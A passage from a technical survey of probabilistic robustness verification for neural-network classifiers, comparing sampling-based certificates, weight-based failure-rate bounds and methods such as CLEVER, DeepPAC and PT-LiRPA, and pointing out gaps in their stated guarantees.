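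Repeating the run does not rule out failures, because every run can miss the same ones. Suppose the score rises gently towards one side of the ball and peaks there just below zero, while the failures lie in a small isolated pocket on the other side, with a probability of one in a million. The 10,000 initial samples have about a 1% chance of hitting the pocket. If none does, the surviving samples gather near the peak, and moves too short to cross the ball never reach the pocket. The run then ends at P_min and returns zero. P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in the training experiment, but it only sets when the algorithm stops, so a result of zero does not establish that p is that small. A failure that the algorithm does find is conclusive, since anyone can check it by running the network.

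### Sequential tests with a guarantee

Independent draws support a guarantee, but it is difficult to keep their number down. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built PROVERO, a tool that decides whether p is below a threshold θ, with a tolerance η. It should answer "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ θ, and "No" with at least that probability if p > θ + η.

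The obvious way to do this is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold. Baluta and colleagues calculate that this takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² draws using Chernoff bounds, which resemble Hoeffding's inequality but get tighter when failures are rare. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 55 million draws, even for a network whose failure rate is 0.3, far above the threshold.

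PROVERO saves draws by asking coarse questions first. To tell whether p is below θ₁ or above θ₂, it needs

(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

draws, which is a small number when the gap is wide. The tool begins with wide gaps on either side of the threshold and halves them until a test gives a clear answer. PROVERO applies the Bonferroni correction, dividing δ by the largest number of tests it might run. For the network with a failure rate of 0.3, it reaches "No" after 4,246 draws.

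The proof assumes only that the samples are drawn independently from the stated distribution, and it assumes nothing about the network. However, its bound on the chance of seeing too many failures holds only for deviations no larger than the true failure rate, and the paper's own settings go beyond that. This error could lead to more wrong "No" answers than promised. It does not lead to false certificates, because those depend on the chance of seeing too few failures, and the bound on that chance is valid.

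Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 MNIST and five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million neurons, sampling perturbations uniformly from a norm ball. ERAN, a deterministic verifier that they considered the most scalable available, timed out on all five ImageNet networks, while PROVERO gave a definite answer in over 98% of cases within 2,000 seconds. On the MNIST networks, with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image, 687 times fewer than the obvious method.

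At those settings, a "Yes" establishes only that p is at most θ + η = 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. The rule for clean trials, n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, gives the same certificate after 4,187 draws without a failure. PROVERO's extra draws mainly reduce the chance of rejecting a good network, such as one with a true failure rate of 0.0001, which would fail the clean-trials test about a third of the time.

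Baluta and colleagues also checked a PixelDP network on 25 images, at five times the radius that PixelDP had certified for each. PROVERO returned "Yes" with θ = η = 0.01, which means at most 2% of the perturbations in the larger ball change the network's prediction. The paper gives 1%, but a "Yes" at these settings rules out only rates above θ + η. PixelDP's certificate covers every perturbation in the smaller ball, so neither result implies the other.

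### Rotations and other image transformations

Sampling works just as well for rotations, shifts or changes of brightness as for perturbations within a norm ball, as long as the assessor can generate them at random. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) uses sampling to certify networks on CIFAR-10 against rotations of up to 10° either way, shifts of up to 20% of the image's width and brightness changes of up to 40%, with wider ranges for MNIST.

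They do not count failures. For each transformed image they record Z, the largest change in any class probability. If d is half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original image, the answer cannot change while Z < d. The failure rate is therefore at most Pr[Z ≥ d], and for any t > 0 the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives

Pr[Z ≥ d] ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td).

Unlike counting, this takes into account how close the successes came to failing. The expectation on the right is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it from 200 transformed images, repeat this 30 times, take the largest result and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. This takes 6,000 runs of the network per image.

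The theorem bounds the probability that the result is still too low, but it assumes that the coefficient of variation of e^(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean, is about 1. In that case the probability of error is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵; if the coefficient is 10, the same formula gives 55%. The procedure does not check the coefficient, and rare, severe failures make it large.

Suppose one rotation in 10,000 flips the answer completely and the others leave the class probabilities unchanged. A sample of 6,000 contains none of the bad rotations 55% of the time, and the procedure then returns a bound of practically zero. Counting failures would be safer here, since 6,000 trials without a failure show with 99.9% confidence that p is at most 0.00115, whatever the distribution of Z. The proof also assumes that t is fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries 500 values of t on each sample and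 keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

PRoA, a 2022 method for the same kinds of transformation, relies more directly on counting failures among samples. According to Zhao, it combines plain sampling with an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality, whose slightly wider margin lets the assessor stop sampling early on easy cases. It assumes that the draws are independent and that the distribution of transformations is known.

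Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that PRoA relies on the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximation to the binomial distribution that can be inaccurate when samples are small or failures are rare. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which hold at every sample size.

### Fitting a shape around the outputs

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) estimates both where a network's outputs lie and how often they are safe. The method runs the network on N random inputs and fits a simple shape, such as a ball, around the outputs. It then checks whether the whole shape lies in the safe region, which for a classifier could be the region where the right class outscores a rival. If it does, any new output that lands inside the shape is safe.

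A theorem from the scenario approach, a sampling method popular in control engineering, gives the number of draws. If the shape has q adjustable parameters and

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + q),

then with confidence 1 − δ it contains at least a share 1 − ε of future outputs. The theorem requires independent draws from a known input distribution, and the fitting must be a convex optimization problem, which means that any local optimum is also the best solution overall. Convexity restricts the choice of shapes but not the network, and balls in any norm qualify.

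In the main example, a network with five inputs and two outputs receives uniform noise of up to 0.1 in each input. The method fits an ellipse with fixed proportions to the outputs, which leaves three parameters, two for the centre and one for the size. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 291 draws. The clean-trials rule would need only 116 to certify the failure rate, so the other 175 are needed to locate the outputs.

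However, the example does not quite satisfy the theorem, which assumes that the family of shapes was fixed before sampling. Anderson and Sojoudi's general procedure also requires this, but in the example they take the ellipse's proportions from the same 291 outputs. Taking the proportions from a separate batch would fix the problem.

### From one input to a population

A certificate for one photograph does not carry over to the next, and a buyer of the network cares about inputs that nobody has seen yet. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a property of the whole network that later work calls probabilistic Lipschitzness. They draw two inputs independently from the real-world distribution and require that

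Pr[‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ ≤ k·‖X − X′‖, given ‖X − X′‖ ≤ r] ≥ 1 − ε,

where f is the network's vector of scores. In words, nearby inputs should almost always get scores that differ by at most k times the distance between them.

Their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side and works backwards from the outputs to a set of regions that contains every violating pair. It then samples inside those regions to estimate how much of them violates the condition. This concentrates the samples where violations can occur. But the algorithm compares the estimate with ε without allowing for sampling error, so its result comes with no stated confidence level. The paper reports no experiments.

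The property has two drawbacks. Two independently drawn photographs are almost never close together, so image data rarely meet the condition on distance. And a small change in the scores can still change the answer near a decision boundary, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

Total statistical robustness avoids both problems by averaging probabilistic robustness over the inputs:

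TSR = E[PR(X; D)], with X drawn from the population of inputs.

Zhao traces the measure to work from 2021 that ran multi-level splitting at each sampled input and averaged the results. An assessor can certify the average more easily by drawing a fresh input for each trial and perturbing it once. The trials are then independent, so the binomial bounds apply with the same sample sizes as for a single input.

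An average failure rate doesn't show how the failures are spread across inputs. An average of 0.001 could mean that every input fails on one perturbation in a thousand, or that one input in a thousand fails on every perturbation.

Li and colleagues show how failure rates vary across inputs. For each threshold t, they estimate the share of inputs whose individual failure rate is at most t, and plot this share as a curve. Their inputs come from a probabilistic program, a generative model that learns from examples and generates new handwritten characters. They draw perturbations uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. Their guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, covers only plain sampling, which becomes infeasible when t is as small as 10⁻¹⁰.

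Their faster method, ACE, draws 200 perturbations of each character and assumes the resulting margins are normally distributed, so it can calculate a failure rate from their mean and standard deviation alone. ACE then corrects these predictions by comparing some of them with results from multi-level splitting. On 800 characters, using splitting on 60 of them, ACE estimated that 95.0% had failure rates of at most 10⁻⁵ and 73.5% had rates of at most 10⁻¹⁵. The run took just under two hours. In about the same time, plain sampling covered 25 characters, and its estimates varied about eleven times as much from run to run.

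ACE extrapolates to estimate very small failure rates. Under a normal distribution, a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ puts the decision boundary 7.9 standard deviations from the mean, while 200 draws seldom reach beyond three. Li and colleagues report that margins are close to normal for small perturbations, but this is little evidence about the distribution that far from the mean. The correction comes from runs of multilevel splitting with 200 samples and 10 moves per level, far fewer than the 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves that Webb and colleagues used for their small collision network.

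Mu and Lim return to a single average, which they call tower robustness. It differs from total statistical robustness in requiring the correct label instead of an unchanged one. They test for each image whether its failure rate is at most κ, using an exact binomial test with error probability α. If a share v of all images would pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)·(v − α)/(1 + α).

With Mu and Lim's default settings of κ = α = 0.1, this bound cannot exceed 74% even if every image passes. Smaller values allow higher bounds, and the best CIFAR-10 network reached over 90.6% for uniform perturbations of up to 8/255. The formula is valid for the share v in the whole population, but Mu and Lim use the share among 10,000 test images without a margin for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, that margin is about two percentage points at 99.9% confidence. The correction is small, but the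 published bounds are not certificates without it.

All of these methods assume a distribution of perturbations, and sampling from it cannot show whether real perturbations follow a different one. The table lists what each method assumes and who has to supply it.

| Method | Distribution it assumes | Who supplies it | Guarantee from a finite sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level splitting (Webb and colleagues) | any perturbation distribution, uniform in the experiments | the assessor | none |
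| PROVERO (Baluta and colleagues) | any perturbation distribution, uniform in the experiments | the assessor | yes, for independent draws |
| CC-Cert (Pautov and colleagues) | random transformations within set ranges | the assessor | only if e^(tZ) varies little and t is fixed beforehand |
| PRoA | random transformations | the assessor | yes, for independent draws |
| Scenario approach (Anderson and Sojoudi) | a known distribution of inputs | whoever models the inputs | yes, if the fitting is convex and the shapes are fixed beforehand |
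| Probabilistic Lipschitzness (Mangal and colleagues) | real-world inputs, or a standard distribution if that is unknown | the source of the data, or else the assessor | none stated |
| Total statistical robustness | real-world inputs and a perturbation distribution | the source of the data and the assessor | yes, with one perturbation for each fresh input |
| ACE (Li and colleagues) | inputs from a probabilistic program, uniform perturbations | the program's designer and the assessor | none (plain sampling has one) |
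| Tower robustness (Mu and Lim) | real-world inputs, uniform perturbations | the source of the data and the assessor | only with a margin for the choice of test images |

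## Bounding failure rates under random perturbations from the network's weights

Sampling treats the network as a black box, so its certificates have a chance δ of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. An assessor who has the weights can avoid that risk by calculating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of estimating the rate from samples. The certificate still allows the network to fail on a share ε of perturbations, but this bound is as certain as a deterministic proof.

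### The tail of a linear function

*PROVEN* starts from the linear function a·x′ + b that linear bound propagation places below the network's margin over a rival class. A random perturbation u within the ball can push the margin to zero or below only if it does the same to the linear function, so

Pr[margin at x + u ≤ 0] ≤ Pr[a·(x + u) + b ≤ 0].

Unlike the left side, which involves the whole network, the right side involves only a weighted sum of the noise, a·u. If μ = a·x + b is the value of the linear bound at the clean input, the right side is the probability that a·u ≤ −μ.

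Suppose the coordinates of u are independent, have mean zero and lie between −r and r. Each term aᵢuᵢ ranges over an interval of length 2r|aᵢ|, and for positive μ Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[failure] ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²‖a‖₂²)).

A worst-case certificate needs μ > r‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because an attacker can shift every pixel in its most harmful direction at once. Independent noise almost never does this, and the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel.

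An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight is 1, the worst-case certificate requires μ to exceed 784r. Hoeffding's inequality certifies a failure rate of 0.0001 once μ reaches about 120r, because ‖a‖₂ is 28. For the same linear function, the probabilistic certificate could therefore tolerate 6.5 times as much noise. The advantage comes from spreading the weight over many pixels. If 18 or fewer pixels share the weight equally, the worst-case condition is easier to meet.

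This bound covers one rival class, so covering all nine rivals of a digit means adding nine such bounds, which raises the margin needed over each by about 11%. The 99.99% is the share of perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. *PROVEN* calls it a confidence level, but it involves no sampling error.

### Why the measured gains are smaller

The gains in practice are well below 6.5-fold. At a failure rate of 0.0001, the preprint of *PROVEN* reports a radius 78.9% larger than CROWN's for a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. The gain is 76.1% for two layers of 1,024 neurons, 33.9% for four such layers and 10.6% for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. (The preprint's introduction gives 32.8% as the maximum for large networks, but that figure is for a network with arctan neurons instead of ReLUs.) The conference version of *PROVEN* adds convolutional networks, with gains of up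 to 250% over a worst-case method called CNN-Cert.

The reason is that a and b define a linear function that is valid only in the ball for which the verifier computed it. To certify more noise, the verifier has to recompute a and b over a larger ball, where more neurons can be either on or off and the lines bounding each neuron lie further apart. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so μ falls as r grows.

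This happens abruptly in the preprint's results. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius is 0.00209 if one perturbation in 10,000 may fail and 0.00210 if 95% may. At that radius, the linear bound has fallen almost to zero at the clean input, although the network's true margin there has not changed, so a sharper probability inequality would hardly help. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to tighten the linear bounds, but the resulting bounds are not certain to hold.

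The preprint describes the noise in its experiment as confined to the worst-case radius, which is puzzling because no perturbation within that radius can cause a failure. The percentages make sense as gains only if the noise grew with the radius being tested.

### Noise that leaves the ball

If the noise is Gaussian, the linear function's failure probability can be calculated exactly instead of bounded with Hoeffding's inequality. When u has covariance matrix Σ, a·u is Gaussian with variance aΣaᵀ, and the linear function fails with probability Φ(−μ/√(aΣaᵀ)). But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can fall outside the ball, where the linear bound may be wrong.

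*PROVEN* keeps the standard deviation of the noise below a third of the ball's radius, so that 99.7% of the noise lies inside the ball, and presents the result as an approximation. But the 99.7% applies to each pixel separately. If the pixels are independent, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image stay within three standard deviations only 12% of the time. The failure rate in a sound certificate has to include the probability that the noise leaves the ball, which *PROVEN* omits. Reducing that probability to 0.001% would require a ball that extends 5.7 standard deviations in every coordinate, and the linear bound is much looser over a ball that large.

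### Splitting the input region

Input splitting, which deterministic verifiers use when a linear bound is too loose, also works for probabilities. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use it to squeeze the failure rate p between a lower and an upper bound:

1. Start with one box that contains all possible inputs, and with the bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.
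2. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability and run CROWN on each.
3. If the network is safe throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound. If it fails throughout, add the probability to the lower bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The earlier toy network, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, shows how the bounds tighten. If x is uniform on [−1, 1] and outputs below −0.3 count as failures, the failure probability p is 0.35. Splitting the interval at 0 shows that no input in the right half fails, so p ≤ 0.5. Splitting the left half at −0.5 shows that every input in the leftmost quarter of the interval fails, so p ≥ 0.25. Splitting the remaining quarter at −0.25 shows that no input between −0.25 and 0 fails, which lowers the upper bound to 0.375.

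The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the algorithm, because the boxes do not overlap and CROWN is sound. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two bounds converge to p if the rules for choosing and splitting boxes are suitable and exact ties between classes have probability zero. The algorithm can then decide whether p is below a given threshold, unless the threshold equals p. This may take a very long time, because the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem.

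The method needs an input distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent, that probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Bayesian networks, which specify how each variable depends on others, also work. The boxes can be unbounded, so Gaussian tails need no special treatment. The implementation does not account for rounding errors.

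Boetius and colleagues tested branch and bound on the aircraft collision avoidance networks from *Reluplex*, which have five inputs, using a desktop computer without a graphics card. One of these networks violates a safety property on 1.43% of uniformly drawn inputs, a rate that an exact method took almost nine hours to compute. Branch and bound narrowed the rate to between 0.17% and 2.92% in ten seconds, 0.61% and 2.26% in a minute, and 1.12% and 1.75% in an hour. Testing a million random inputs, which is quick on a network this small, would typically give an upper bound of about 1.47% at 99.9% confidence. Branch and bound takes much more computation to reach a similar bound, but it removes the remaining 0.1% of doubt.

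The method is still much faster than earlier deterministic ones. On 125 robustness problems in which two of the five inputs vary, it took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes on better hardware.

The algorithm's running time depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. In a fairness benchmark built from US census data, it handled networks of ten neurons with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes, but did not finish within an hour with eight. Widening a four-input network to 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time, though Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks had not learned anything more complicated.

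### Probabilistic hulls

Cutting boxes in half wastes computation on regions far from the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the boundary first. They run the network on random points in a box, favour points whose outputs are close to the boundary, and fit a regression tree, which splits the space along one variable at a time. The tree's boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, tend to be large where the network is clearly safe or unsafe and small near the boundary.

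CROWN then checks each hull. The method uses the random points only to choose where to cut, so an unlucky sample slows the search but cannot produce a false certificate. The search covers a bounded region that contains more than 99.999% of the Gaussian noise, and the noise outside that region counts as undecided.

On nine of the collision avoidance networks, the method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided after running for 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics card. ProbStar, an earlier verifier limited to ReLU networks, left 4.6% to 12.0% undecided and took longer on every network. Basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours, but this baseline always splits a box by halving its longest side, and Boetius and colleagues had already found a better splitting rule.

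The results for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons are less encouraging. The runs took only 13 to 34 seconds, but the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%, and an interval 65 percentage points wide gives little information about whether the rocket will land safely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode as inputs are added.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

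An image has too many inputs for this approach, because halving the range of one of 784 pixels barely tightens the bounds. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on whether a neuron is on or off, as the leading deterministic verifiers do. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the bounds are exact.

They compared the approach with their own implementation of *PROVEN* and with the input-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues. Each problem was to decide whether the network gives the desired output for at least 95% of small Gaussian perturbations, truncated to the ball that holds 99.7% of them. For images, the correct class had to score higher than one randomly chosen other class. The table gives the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes, using the better of two neuron-splitting rules.

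| Problem | Inputs | Single linear bound | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting inputs works better when there are only a few of them, while splitting neurons works better on images. Splitting neurons, however, produces irregular regions bounded by many planes instead of boxes, and the probabilities of these regions are hard to calculate in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random draws, which reintroduces sampling error.

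The reported confidence is above 99.99% in nearly all cases, but the formula behind it accounts only for the final check, while the algorithm checks after every split. Plain sampling can certify the same 5% bound on the failure rate at 99.99% confidence after 185 runs of the network without a failure. Neuron splitting as implemented therefore loses the main advantage of using the weights. It would regain that advantage if the probabilities of the pieces could be calculated exactly.

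### What correlated noise does to the bound

The large improvement from Hoeffding's inequality depends on the noise being independent across pixels. In the earlier example with 784 unit weights and μ = 120r, independent noise causes failure at most 0.01% of the time. Suppose the noise is instead a change in brightness that shifts every pixel by the same amount, drawn uniformly from [−r, r]. The noise in each pixel still has mean zero and stays within its limits, but the pixels' contributions no longer cancel. The linear function fails whenever the shift is below −0.153r, which happens 42% of the time.

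Much weaker correlation can still raise the failure rate sharply. With Gaussian noise and a margin that gives a failure rate of 0.01% when the pixels are independent, a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of pixels triples the standard deviation of the sum and raises the failure rate to over 10%. Correlation can also lower the failure rate. If half the weights were +1 and half −1, the brightness change would cancel completely.

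Correlation between pixels can be handled if it is known. The Gaussian formula in *PROVEN* accepts any covariance matrix, and Boetius and colleagues convert independent Gaussian noise into correlated noise by placing an extra linear layer in front of the network. Unknown correlation is harder to handle. Suppose a single coin flip decides whether all pixels move by r in their harmful directions or all in their harmless ones. The pixels then satisfy every condition of Hoeffding's inequality except independence, yet the linear function fails half the time for every μ up to r‖a‖₁. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence must therefore use the worst-case condition.

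Some methods also assume independence inside the network. Wang and Tsiotras point out that a 2023 technique based on characteristic functions treats the neurons in each layer as independent. Neurons that share inputs are usually dependent, even when the inputs are independent of each other.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. The method accepts a range of possible copulas and a range of possible distributions for each input, and calculates bounds that hold for every combination. For example, if two inputs each stay within some limits 90% of the time, both do so 81% of the time if they are independent, but between 80% and 90% of the time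 if their dependence is unknown.

The method divides each input's range into intervals, bounds the probability of every cell in the resulting grid, and propagates the cells through the network layer by layer. Its drawback is the size of the grid, which at ten intervals per input has 100,000 cells for a network with five inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

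## Inferring the worst case from random samples

Calculations from the weights become too slow when the input is an image. Sampling is faster, but counting failures among the samples can only certify a failure rate. Some methods instead use random samples to conclude, at a stated confidence level, that no perturbation in the ball changes the network's answer.

Inferring the worst case from random samples is difficult because the samples can miss a small region where the network fails. Suppose a network is right everywhere in the ball except in one such region, which a uniformly drawn perturbation hits with probability p. A sample of n perturbations misses the region with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is 350,000, that probability is 70%. If the network classifies all 350,000 samples correctly, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at most 0.00002. But we can't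 tell how badly the network behaves inside the region, because the samples look the same whether the margin there falls just below zero or to −1,000.

In high dimensions, random samples can miss the region even if it is wide along every axis. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a region that spans 95% of each pixel's permitted range takes up only 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the ℓ∞ ball, so a random sample of any feasible size would almost certainly miss it.

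A claim about the worst case therefore needs an assumption about the part of the ball that nobody sampled. One candidate is smoothness. A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved, so a high bump must also be wide. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives the chance that n uniform samples from a d-dimensional cube with sides s find a bump of height h:

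1 − (1 − (2h/(Ls))^d)ⁿ.

If the bump spans half the cube's width in each dimension, a random sample lands in it with probability 1/32 when there are five inputs and about 10⁻²³⁶ when there are 784.

The formula also requires L, which is usually unknown. A safe radius needs an upper bound on L, but *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that a sample that leaves out any point can support only a lower confidence bound, because L is a supremum over the whole space.

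### CLEVER: extrapolating from the steepest gradients

CLEVER estimates L by adding an assumption about the shape of a distribution's tail. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a sound theorem. If the margin over a rival class is m(x) and its Lipschitz constant within distance R of x is L, the margin cannot reach zero within

min(m(x)/L, R).

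With a margin of 2 and L = 10, for example, the radius is 0.2. L is the largest norm of the margin's gradient in the ball, and CLEVER estimates it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the 500 maxima.
4. Use the fitted endpoint as L.

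The justification comes from extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maxima of ever larger batches converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because gradient norms are bounded. However, the rescaled maxima of a bounded quantity can also converge to a Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint, or have no limiting distribution. Strictly speaking, ReLU networks have no limit of the required kind, because they are linear on each of finitely many pieces and so their gradients take only finitely many values.

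Weng and colleagues support their choice of the reverse Weibull distribution with a goodness-of-fit test, which accepted it for nearly all images. The test compares the fitted curve with the 500 observed maxima, but the curve's endpoint lies beyond them. If all 512,000 sampled points missed a small region of steep gradients, the fit would be just as good.

Attacks provide a harder test, since an adversarial example closer to the input than the CLEVER score proves the score too high. On ImageNet, this happened in the ℓ2 norm for up to 25% of images with Inception-v3, but for at most 4% with two other networks. It never happened in the ℓ∞ norm. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. Webb and colleagues object that the score is "often" above a known upper bound, which is fair for Inception-v3 but not for the other two networks.

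### Masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the score can be wrong by any amount. If a vulnerable network's inputs are rounded to 255 levels before the first layer, the network works as before, because ordinary images already have about that many brightness levels. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score.

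A staircase function is not Lipschitz, so CLEVER's theorem does not cover it. Goodfellow fixes the example by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one falls towards zero. For MNIST images the ramps have to be extremely narrow, because every pixel of all 512,000 samples must miss them. If the ramps take up one ten-billionth of each step, all the pixels miss them 96% of the time.

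The problem can also arise by accident. Computers round numbers, so even a function that is smooth in theory changes in tiny steps when computed, and a saturated neuron's gradient can round to zero. CLEVER's score does not show when this has happened. The score is an estimate of a bound, which Goodfellow points out is not the same as a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intend the method for designers who know the whole network and can work around a staircase function by treating it as the identity function when they compute gradients. CLEVER is also computed from the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer. They tested the workaround on a 121-layer ImageNet network by adding two input transformations that mask gradients. The average ℓ2 score against the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with coarser brightness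 levels and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated the score.

The workaround handles masking that the designer knows about, but the method can still fail without warning, and it still produces an estimate rather than a bound. The same paper proposes a second-order score based on how fast the gradient changes. That score requires the largest curvature in the ball, which Weng and colleagues again estimate by fitting a distribution to samples.

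### DeepPAC: learning a simple model of the network

Another option is to assume that the network behaves almost like a simple function inside the ball. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) do this in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, using a tool called DeepPAC ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The tool samples the ball uniformly. For each rival class, it fits a linear function to the rival's score minus the right class's score, choosing the coefficients that minimise λ, the largest error on any sample. It then calculates the linear function's maximum over the ball. If that maximum plus λ is negative for every rival, it declares the network "PAC-model robust".

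The scenario approach determines the sample size, which grows with the number of coefficients. An MNIST classifier needs 7,065 coefficients, so fitting them all at once with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 would require about 1.4 million samples. DeepPAC therefore makes a rough fit first, freezes all but the largest coefficients, and refits those on fresh samples. Refitting 50 coefficients requires about 11,600 samples.

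The linear function plus λ is negative throughout the ball, but the network stays within λ of the linear function only on a share 1 − ε of the ball. The verdict therefore establishes only that the network's failure rate is at most ε, here 1%. Counting failures could certify the same bound with 691 trials without a failure.

DeepPAC still estimates the worst case much better than counting does. On 12 MNIST networks, PROVERO usually accepted perturbations of more than 100 brightness steps out of 255, far beyond the distance at which a standard attack found adversarial examples. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the largest radius that the verifier ERAN could prove and the smallest at which the attack succeeded. DeepPAC does better because it evaluates the linear function at its worst corner of the ball, where uniform samples never land.

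The accuracy of that extrapolation depends on how close to linear the network is, and little on the statistical guarantee. When Li and colleagues loosened the permitted ε and δ by factors of 10 and 100 in turn, the estimated radii on CIFAR-10 changed by at most one brightness step.

DeepPAC also runs on large networks. With 121,600 samples per image, it accepted 30 of 50 ImageNet images for one ResNet-50 network at a radius of 4/255, with ten possible classes. It can find candidate attacks as well. For a photograph of a dandelion, the worst corner of its linear model caused a commercial image-recognition service to return the label "sky".

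### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges inside a verifier

In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli replace the intervals that linear bound propagation proves for each neuron with narrower, sampled ranges. Their method, PT-LiRPA, works as follows:

1. Run n random inputs from the ball through the network and record the smallest and largest weighted sum at each neuron.
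2. Widen each range by a correction for values that the sample missed.
3. Compute the linear bounds as usual, with the widened ranges in place of the proven intervals.
4. If the result is inconclusive, split the problem and repeat with fresh ranges for each piece.

In a toy network with two inputs, the true minimum of the output is −33 and CROWN's lower bound is −42. Ranges from 10,000 samples improve the bound to −34.4, or −34.9 with the correction.

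Without the correction, a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks guarantees that the final bound holds on a chosen share of the ball. This certifies only a failure rate, which counting trials without failures would do with fewer samples. The paper's sample-size formula also covers only one end of each range. Covering 95% of values with 95% confidence takes 59 draws for one end but 93 for both.

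The main theorem extends the claim to the whole ball with extreme value theory. The correction at each end is a multiple of the gap between the two most extreme sampled values. The multiple depends on δ′, the permitted chance of error at that end, and on the shape of the tail, which PT-LiRPA estimates from the other extreme values. If all the ranges of a network with m neurons are correct, the linear bound holds for every input in the ball, and the theorem puts the probability of this at

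1 − 2mδ′ or more.

The theorem requires independent, uniform samples and a tail that follows a particular limiting law. According to Marzari and colleagues, smooth networks meet the tail condition. For ReLU networks, they propose splitting the ball into pieces on which the network is linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The theorem also gives no formula for the number of samples, n. Marzari and colleagues chose 350,000 after finding that the ranges in a large network barely changed beyond 300,000.

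With that sample size, PT-LiRPA certified ℓ∞ radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with ten images per network. Its radii were 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as those from newer worst-case verifiers. Marzari and colleagues also added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. The table shows how many properties were proved, refuted and left undecided.

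| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | With PT-LiRPA | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s → 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s → 92 s |
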